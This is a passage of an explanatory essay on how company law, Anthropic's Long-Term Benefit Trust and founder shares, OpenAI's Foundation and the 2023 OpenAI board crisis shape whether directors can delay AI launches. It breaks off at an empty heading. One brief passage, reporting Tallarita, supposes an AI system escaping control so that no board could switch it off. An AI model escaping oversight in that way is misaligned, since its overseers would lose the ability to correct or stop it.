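The same test also protects a board that launches. The board could say that it doubted the staff's estimate, or that a rival would release a similar model within weeks. If the company were private, shareholders would need $1.2 billion worth of shares to sue, and they would have to learn about the decision in time to ask a judge to stop the launch. Afterwards they would struggle to claim damages, since the launch made the company money. They would have the best chance if the board's minutes didn't mention the public's interest,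 or if a director's bonus depended on the launch date, because the board would then lose the statute's protection.

OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on paper. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that the company agreed with two attorneys general that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. Refusing to delay could breach that rule even if the directors had balanced the competing interests reasonably.

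If a charity owned and ran the developer outright, its board could delay a launch without calculating anyone's profit, as long as the lost revenue did not endanger the charity. An attorney general who objected to a launch would argue that the board had put money ahead of the charity's purpose. The directors would reply that the revenue pays for beneficial research, and the attorney general might struggle to prove them wrong about a single release.

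### What *Musk v. Altman* left open

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, when it was a charity or becoming a more commercial organisation. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He alleged that they had betrayed the purpose of his gifts by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-seeking business.

The case depended first on whether those gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require the recipient to use them for a particular charitable purpose. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated in March 2025 that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan to free its commercial company from the nonprofit's control if such a trust existed.

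In a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces, the judge considered OpenAI's argument that a donor could not sue. She traced California law back to 1964, when the state's Supreme Court let trustees and others with a special interest enforce charitable trusts, which until then only the attorney general could do. She held that donors who create such a trust can also sue, and that Musk did not lose that right by giving through intermediaries.

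The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. Musk maintained that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit, while OpenAI maintained that he had donated for its general purposes, which would not create a trust. The evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017. Brockman wrote, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into a for-profit subsidiary.

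The jurors did not decide the merits of Musk's claims. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, they took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. His lawyers argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when an investment by Microsoft removed the caps on investors' profits, while OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary created in 2019. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The judge suggested he would find that difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

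So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding mission. The ruling on donors is useful to future plaintiffs, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and other judges may disagree. It would not help users or members of the public who gave nothing. The deadline for suing is a particular problem when a charity changes gradually, because a donor may have no breach to sue over at the first sign of change and may be too late by the time the change is unmistakable.

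### Does the legal form change anything?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that a company's legal form changes little. Alphabet is an ordinary company, OpenAI began as a charity and became a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combined that form with a trust. All three say they aim to benefit humanity, and all three need vast sums to train and run their models. Lévesque compares their conduct and concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market".

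The law makes Lévesque's conclusion plausible, though the comparison covers only three companies and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary company. In the invented example, a board could refuse the delay under either for-profit form and would probably win in court.

A company's legal form can protect directors who choose restraint, even if it can't make them choose it. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* takes roughly this position, arguing that form "widens the freedom to choose". This is right, but the added freedom is smaller than companies' descriptions may suggest, because the business judgment rule already protects most cautious decisions. The added freedom is most valuable when directors can't honestly claim that caution will be profitable, or when a buyer offers a high price for the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company for cash must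 seek the best price for shareholders, while those of a public benefit corporation can also consider what the buyer would do with the technology.

Protection from shareholders may also fail to address the main threat to a private AI company's mission. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the greatest danger may come from other groups around the company in the technology industry. A balancing duty does not stop staff from resigning or a supplier from withholding computing power.

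*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of the AI Now report, predicts that going public will further weaken AI developers' incentive to put mission above profit, but will also give activist shareholders and securities law a larger role. Securities law lets investors sue over false statements, and their claims depend heavily on how a promise is worded. Courts dismissed claims over Tesla's description of safety as "paramount", treating it as sales talk. But a judge let investors pursue General Motors and its driverless-car company Cruise over the phrase "human out of the loop", because remote operators had been intervening every four or five miles. A developer therefore takes little legal risk by telling investors it puts safety first, but it could be sued for saying it runs a particular test before every release if it does not.

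## Who appoints the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Company law lets directors sacrifice profit for the public good but seldom requires it, so a lot depends on who the directors are. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a body that is supposed to put the mission before profit has the power to choose most or all of the directors. Directors usually want to keep their seats, and a director who votes to delay a profitable model has less reason to fear removal if the people who can remove them own no shares.

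When Anthropic published its governance plan in 2023, it argued that directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh harm to outsiders, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic wanted some of its directors to also answer to someone other than shareholders.

People who bear none of the cost can also use such power badly. When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states then sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. A company that sets up such a body must therefore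 decide who, if anyone, can overrule it.

### The trust from 2023 to the listing

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust into investment documents in 2021 and set up the trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. It is a "purpose trust", so its trustees pursue a stated purpose, the same one as Anthropic's, rather than managing property for named people as most trustees do.

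At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic said it expanded the trust's power gradually because young companies often work best with few people in charge, and because it wanted room to correct an experiment. The board now has seven seats, and according to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026.

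The trust did not always use that right in full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, six weeks before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, so for several months the directors chosen by the trust could not have outvoted the others.

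### Who the trustees are and what they can do

Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is also a trustee. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

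Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees now appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do such a committee's work, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over the board. Advance notice gives management a chance to object to an appointment, but not to veto it.

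Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can have personal reasons to stay on good terms with it. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a senior post at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, and Anthropic could remove that reason by refusing to hire trustees for a few years after they leave.

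The trustees' formal powers are narrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They advise the company's leaders, and the company must notify them before certain large steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Otherwise they act through the directors they choose.

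Even those directors might not be the ones who decide whether to release a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If managers can release a model without asking the board, the trust's only remedy may be to replace directors afterwards.

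### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give the seven co-founders voting control in most matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. As a result, the co-founders hold a single Class F share, through a company they jointly own, that carries 50.1 percent of the general votes. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary Class A shares Anthropic later sells to the public.

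The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98 percent and keep a say over the Class F share. Founders who have given away most of their stock have less to gain from rushing a launch, but they also have less to lose if they run the company badly, which is the usual objection to giving votes to people who own little stock.

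The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites the founders' letter to investors, in which they write that their extra votes will then pass to ordinary shareholders. Vonk adds that this could happen in five years or in thirty.

At that point the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile buyers, because a buyer who wins one annual election replaces only about a third of the directors. The trust's Class T share does not expire, so the trust would keep electing a majority. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

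### A vote in which every public shareholder opposes the founders

Suppose Anthropic's founders back three candidates for the board seats that shareholders fill, and ask shareholders to reject a proposal for an outside review of the company's safety testing. Suppose also that every other holder of Class A stock votes for three rival candidates and for the review.

The founders win every vote on this ballot because their Class F share alone supplies 50.1 percent of the votes. They can also add the votes of their Class A shares, which leaves their opponents with less than 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google can't help either side because their shares carry no vote on general matters. The trust's four seats are not on this ballot.

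| Question | Who decides it | What happens in this dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the seven board seats | Class F and Class A together | The founders' candidates win all three |
| The other four seats | The trustees, through Class T | Neither the founders nor the public has a vote |
| A proposal from shareholders | Class F and Class A together | The founders defeat it |
| A merger or a change to the charter | Under Delaware law, generally the board and then the shareholders | The trust's directors can refuse to put it forward, and the founders can vote it down |
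| A decision the board makes itself, such as delaying a model | The seven directors | The trust's four can outvote the founders' three |

Public shareholders would prevail only if the founders disagreed with each other. When a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 80 percent of Class A votes went against the founders' candidates, so would 80 percent of the Class F votes, and the rival candidates would win easily.

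The last row matters most for safety, and the trust has only a slim advantage there, which depends on all four of its directors being in office and voting together. If one of their seats were empty, the board could split three against three, and the founders' side would win if the chief executive kept his deciding vote after the listing. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval, so the trust picks only three directors on its own.

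### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had designed "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained more seats. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an earlier charter that may have been the failsafe. The clause required 85 percent of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own, or a combination of large majorities among particular groups of holders.

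By September 2026 the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' agreement. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to a separate voting agreement, also unpublished, that appears to bind the trust and could in principle require it to choose directors in certain ways.

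The listing brought employees into the arrangement. Staff other than the co-founders receive Class E shares. These carry no claim on profits, and Anthropic's filing gives them a vote "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz states that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

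If that is right, the trustees have less to fear from outside investors than they did in 2023 and more to fear from employees. The founders would need to persuade the staff first, which is a real check if employees joined because they care about safety. But employees own ordinary stock too, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023. Stokel-Walker considers the structure very hard to change because several parties have to agree, but those parties may already be on the founders' side in a dispute with the trustees.

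The filing also addresses what would happen if the Class T share passed to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those provisions leave them a great deal of discretion, as at any public benefit corporation.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that had controlled them, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, has no power over three of the company's seven board seats.

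The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring because both oversee charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was based in California and registered in Delaware. Both set conditions before agreeing not to object. A memorandum with California confirmed the Foundation's power over the directors and gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt the release of a model. Both states expect advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

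Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little real control of the business. She was less confident about the Foundation's directors, many of whom also sit on the commercial company's board, and thought it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

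The overlap makes it harder for the Foundation to use its right to remove the company's directors. If six of the Foundation's eight board members were also directors of the company, and the company's board ignored a serious warning about a model, somebody might propose that the Foundation replace that board. Six of the eight voters would then be judging their own conduct and deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The Foundation would keep its formal right to remove directors, but the other two members could not use it alone.

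The states' conditions partly address this. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be people who were not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs the committee, was one of them. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, just before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Two directors can raise concerns and argue with their colleagues, but they would need support from directors who serve on both boards to remove anybody.

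The advantage of overlap is that a director who serves on both boards knows what the company's board knows, while a wholly separate Foundation would depend on what the company chose to share. Observers get most of that benefit, and because they don't vote, they don't later have to judge their own decisions. Having more observers and fewer shared directors would therefore be an improvement.

### How the two arrangements compare

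| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No financial stake; trustees may later take jobs at the company | Owns a large stake; many of its directors also run the company's board |
| Expertise | Global health, national security, economics, physics | At least two AI specialists, Kolter and Christiano |
| Information | Advance notice of certain large steps; reports from the company | Shared directors and observers attend the company's board |
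| Removing company directors | The four it elected | All of them, at any time |
| Choosing its own successors | Yes, with notice to a committee that includes a founder | Yes |
| Outside checks | Public filings with the securities regulator | Agreements with two attorneys general |

The difference in financial stake is larger than it may look. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, 26 percent of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion, although later share sales have probably reduced the percentage. A delay that took 1 percent off the company's value would then cost the Foundation about $3 billion that it could have spent on health or scientific research. Because the money would go to charity and not to the directors personally, they would have a respectable reason to avoid the delay. Anthropic's trustees do not face this trade-off. Anthropic put about 5 percent of its shares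 into a charitable fund but kept the fund separate from the trust.

The Foundation is probably subject to stronger outside checks than its counterpart at Anthropic. An attorney general can demand documents and go to court, and California has sued OpenAI over the conduct of its agents. That suit concerned harm to the public rather than the Foundation's control of the board, so it is unclear how closely either state will police the agreements. Aprill cautions that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish little.

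Anthropic now has to publish much more, including quarterly accounts and the terms of its share classes, but these documents are written for investors. A member of the public would want to know whether the trustees have ever disagreed with management and what happened when they did, and Anthropic has no particular reason to cover that in financial filings. Publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement, as loops asked, would at least show who can overrule the trustees.

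Both bodies choose their own successors. This keeps investors from filling them with their own candidates, but it can also leave nobody able to object if a group's views become rigid or gradually change. Anthropic's annual terms let the trustees replace a colleague who has stopped paying attention, but also one who raises inconvenient objections.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

Mowshowitz complains that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The change in membership since 2023 supports him. The first five trustees included Christiano, founder of the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute with a long record in national security. None of the four trustees at the time of the listing had made a career in AI safety. Christiano now helps to choose OpenAI's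 directors.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a trustee's job is closer to hiring than to research. When Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that AI was becoming a "defining factor in geopolitical competition" and that the trust needed leaders who understood law, governance and international affairs. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. He also advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, a group of independent scientists. Someone with an established reputation may find it easier to refuse a powerful company than a young specialist who hopes to work in the industry would. Frazier calls the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", a view that makes technical knowledge less important than character.

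The reply would be more convincing if the trustees had used their power to put AI safety specialists on the board. The three directors they had chosen by October 2026 came from entertainment, finance and government, and medicine. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's background is relevant because a drug company has to decide whether trial results justify a launch, and regulators check its decision. But the control of advanced AI systems is not the main field of any trustee or any director they have chosen, so they all depend on Anthropic's staff to explain when a test result is alarming.

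Having one specialist among the five trustees and another in the empty board seat would largely meet the objection. The trust would need different people to deal with present harms. Its members know a lot about global health and national security, but none is known for work on how chatbots affect teenagers or on discrimination by automated systems.

### Founders who answer to no mission

Founders of many technology companies keep control without a trust or foundation. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns don't show whether founders' control is good for anyone other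 than shareholders.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Alphabet's founders have had similar control of their company, which owns Google DeepMind. None of these companies has a separate body that elects directors to protect a public mission. Zuckerberg's majority lets him decide who fills every seat that shareholders elect, so a Meta director who wanted to delay a model against his wishes could expect to lose the seat at the next election.

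Anthropic's founders have less power than that, because they elect only three directors and the trust elects four. It isn't clear that their votes are any more constrained, since directors must balance profit against the public benefit when they govern the company, but shareholders can generally vote as they like. In its filing, Anthropic justifies the Class F share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be fair to say of the seven people who hold the share today, but they would have the same votes if their views changed.

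## Why a board's legal power may fail in practice

Trusts and foundations that choose directors can restrain a company only if the board can enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board could not do so in November 2023. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later he was set to return.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In this theory, a board can always overrule its managers, but it won't want to if they know far more than it does and their aims are not too different from its own. It approves what they propose because its own choice might be worse.

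In the model, the board learns enough to judge a project with probability E, and managers learn enough with probability e. An informed board picks the option it prefers. With probability (1 − E) × e, only the managers are informed, and their proposal goes through. Suppose a board understands one launch in five and managers understand nine in ten. The board then in effect decides 20 percent of launches, the managers decide 72 percent, and neither knows enough to go ahead with the remaining 8 percent.

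The damage depends on how closely the aims of the board and managers match. Aghion and Tirole measure this with α, the share of its best possible result that the board gets when managers choose. With these probabilities, the board achieves about 85 percent of its best result if α is 0.9 and 42 percent if α is 0.3, not counting the effort it spends informing itself.

Managers gain real authority when the board has too much to oversee, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before anyone can intervene. Outside directors who start work only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them. The board's formal power can also reduce what managers tell it, because those whose aims differ greatly from the board's may keep quiet to avoid being overruled. AI could worsen this problem. Using a theoretical model, Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*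 (2026) finds that a chief executive who can get private advice from AI has less reason to share information with directors, and that companies respond by making their boards less independent.

Even a well-informed board can fail. The economist Herbert Simon held that workers accept a boss's choices only within an "area of acceptance". They can quit if a choice falls outside it. At an AI developer, investors and suppliers can also withdraw. A board's decision therefore holds only if enough key staff, funders and suppliers of computing power would rather accept it than leave or retaliate.

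Whether enough employees stay after a board's decision depends partly on what they expect each other to do. Suppose a company needs 300 of its 500 researchers to keep training models, and a rival offers jobs to all of them. A researcher who expects most of her colleagues to stay can safely stay too. But if she expects 300 to leave, she also leaves, even if she thinks the board was right, because she would have no team and her shares may be worth little.

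### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its board had six members, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on it.

- On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chair of the board and resigned that evening.
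- On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not misconduct or a safety problem.
- On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.
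- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman.
- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director from the old board who kept his seat.

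Microsoft also promised to match the staff's pay, so leaving would have cost them very little. They could have lost a lot by staying under the old board, because the dismissal put in doubt a purchase of employees' shares that the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online law journal, Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita remarked that Microsoft's plan was essentially a way to buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

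### What came out later

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the events. As Stokel-Walker recounts, WilmerHale attributed them to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The firm also concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted within its discretion but had rushed, had given Altman no chance to respond and had not expected to destabilise the company.

That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's new chair replied by citing the review's findings.

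Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He had not expected staff to feel strongly about the dismissal. He also described discussions the weekend after the dismissal about a merger with Anthropic, but no merger followed.

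This testimony suggests that the dismissal was less sudden, and the board less well prepared, than they seemed at the time. It also blurs the review's distinction between trust and safety, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety processes. However, Toner and Sutskever were parties to the dispute, and neither said the board was trying to stop a dangerous model.

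The case therefore shows that staff and a wealthy partner can defeat a board with an undisputed right to act, but not that a board can't delay a model. A 90-day delay would leave the chief executive in his job and most of the shares' value intact, and employees who joined partly because of a safety mission might accept it if the board explained its reasons. OpenAI's directors asked employees to accept much more and explained very little. But a chief executive who opposed a delay could rally staff in the same way, and a board that can't credibly threaten to dismiss him has little to bargain with.

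There are hardly any other cases to learn from. According to Fortune, only three companies have ever given people charged with protecting a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* guessed that Anthropic's board has far less practical power than its employees and leaders, but no public dispute has yet tested this.

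### How money shifts real authority

Employees who own shares lose money when a board's caution lowers the share price. If a board announces a launch delay and the price falls by 10 percent, an engineer with $2 million of stock loses $200,000 on paper that day. A stock market listing makes the loss visible at once, but it also lets staff sell some of their shares beforehand, so their wealth depends less on the next launch.

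In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Investors who had reached the cap would gain nothing from a faster launch. But investments very seldom return a hundredfold, and the cap didn't change the incentives of investors below it. Most of the time, they had about as much reason to oppose a delay as ordinary shareholders.

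OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Investors had no vote over the nonprofit, but they could make it expensive to keep the cap. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

Spending commitments have the same effect. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* and related coverage. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, twice the company's annualized revenue for those months. Anthropic must keep growing quickly to pay for them.

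Anthropic could afford to pause. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so losing all its revenue for 90 days would use up about an eighth of the cash. Delaying one model would cost much less. The listing and a private share sale then brought in another $107 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). For now, the pressure against a short delay therefore comes mainly from customers, the share price and the fear of falling behind.

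Executive pay could offset some of this pressure, but few examples exist. The clearest published one is at Microsoft, which was hacked and then, from its 2025 financial year, based a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' annual bonuses on cybersecurity. That rewards executives for protecting the company's products and networks, not for holding back a dangerous model. OpenAI gave Altman no shares in its 2025 restructuring, so he had less to gain personally from a launch, although a chief executive can want growth for other reasons.

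A safety bonus must also be tied to something measurable. Paying managers for having few incidents gives them a reason not to report incidents. In his Jotwell review, the law professor Matteo Gatti notes that pay schemes have generally had little success in advancing social or environmental goals.

Shareholders have pressed for more disclosure but have not won a majority. In December 2023, about 21 percent of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, for a report on misinformation created with AI. Similar proposals in 2024 received about 17 percent at Meta and 18 percent at Alphabet. Proposals asking companies to disclose how they use AI received more support, about 37 percent at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix.

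The 17 percent vote for the Meta proposal understates support among outside investors. If Mark Zuckerberg cast his roughly 60 percent of the votes against it, more than two-fifths of the remaining votes were in favour. But these proposals concerned present harms and disclosure, and a majority vote would have been only advisory.

### Can company governance replace regulation?

Tallarita (2023) thinks corporate governance is not enough, at least for catastrophic risks. Prompted by the events at OpenAI, he argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. Even then, he argues, the profit motive will tend to win, which he calls "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales.

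A board's legal power to put its mission ahead of profit may fail for several reasons. Investors who put in large sums have little interest in drafting an airtight ban on pursuing profit. Even with such a ban, a competitor can hire the company's people and put them to work without the restrictions. And a company that really did renounce profit would attract less money than rivals that left the question vague, which gives the least restricted companies an advantage. OpenAI gave up its profit cap while trying to raise far more money, which fits this last point.

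Tallarita's final argument uses the theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every eventuality, so company law gives someone the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. This right works for an unexpected merger offer or a new competitor, but it fails if an AI system escapes control, because the board's right to switch the system off is then useless. Tallarita therefore wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. Board Agenda quotes him as saying that company governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", though it can help during a transition.

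Neither a board nor a government could switch off an uncontrollable AI system, so both have to act before control is lost. Unlike a board, however, a regulator can bind every company at once. If Microsoft had been under the same restrictions as OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI's staff could not have escaped them by moving there.

Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

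In the meantime, Tallarita recommends trying to make safety profitable and choosing directors more carefully. He thinks directors need a positive reason to pursue the social goal as well as independence from investors. He also wants more "cognitive distance" between directors and developers, meaning a difference in how they see the risks. He suspects that OpenAI's old board had too little of it because it included so many AI experts, which conflicts with the complaint that Anthropic's trust has too few AI experts.

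### The cost of restraint when rivals continue

Competition can make a sensible delay very expensive. For the invented developer worth $60 billion, a 90-day delay would cost $450 million in profit and prevent $675 million in expected harm to the company and the public. But if the developer waits alone, and a rival launches first and permanently takes customers worth 5 percent of the company's value, the delay costs the company $3.45 billion, about five times the harm it prevents. The rival gains most of the extra $3 billion, so most of it is not a loss to society, but the directors still have to explain the loss to their shareholders. If every developer had to wait, the cost would fall back to $450 million.

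Anthropic now makes much the same argument. In June 2026 it supported a slowdown in AI development if developers around the world agreed to it and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In February it had dropped its own pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, justified this to TIME by saying that rivals were racing ahead, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

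Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down only under industry-wide rules. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. The company also warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

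Stock-market investors may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger model first, analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that competition from less restricted Chinese models could lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

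Still, some restraint has survived. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, yet its shares opened 34 percent above the offer price. This is a fairly easy case for restraint, because preventing theft also protects the company's own business.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic kept its limits despite losing a large customer. But its leaders had chosen those limits themselves,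 so the case doesn't show what would happen if a board imposed a limit that management opposed.

The competition argument is much more convincing against a long pause than against a delay of a few weeks. It is also convenient for developers, because each can cite competition from the others.

### What could make a decision hold

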